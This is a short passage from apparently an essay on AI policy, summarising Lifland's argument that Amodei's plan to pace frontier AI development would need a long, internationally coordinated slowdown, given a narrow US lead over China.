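Some safety researchers think Amodei's plan asks too little of the leaders. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very low would take many years of slower development. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so Lifland concludes that the slowdown probably has to be international. Staff and shareholders in San Francisco have very little influence over a laboratory in Hangzhou. At most, they can get their own company to slow down enough, and openly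 enough, to give a government something to offer in negotiations.
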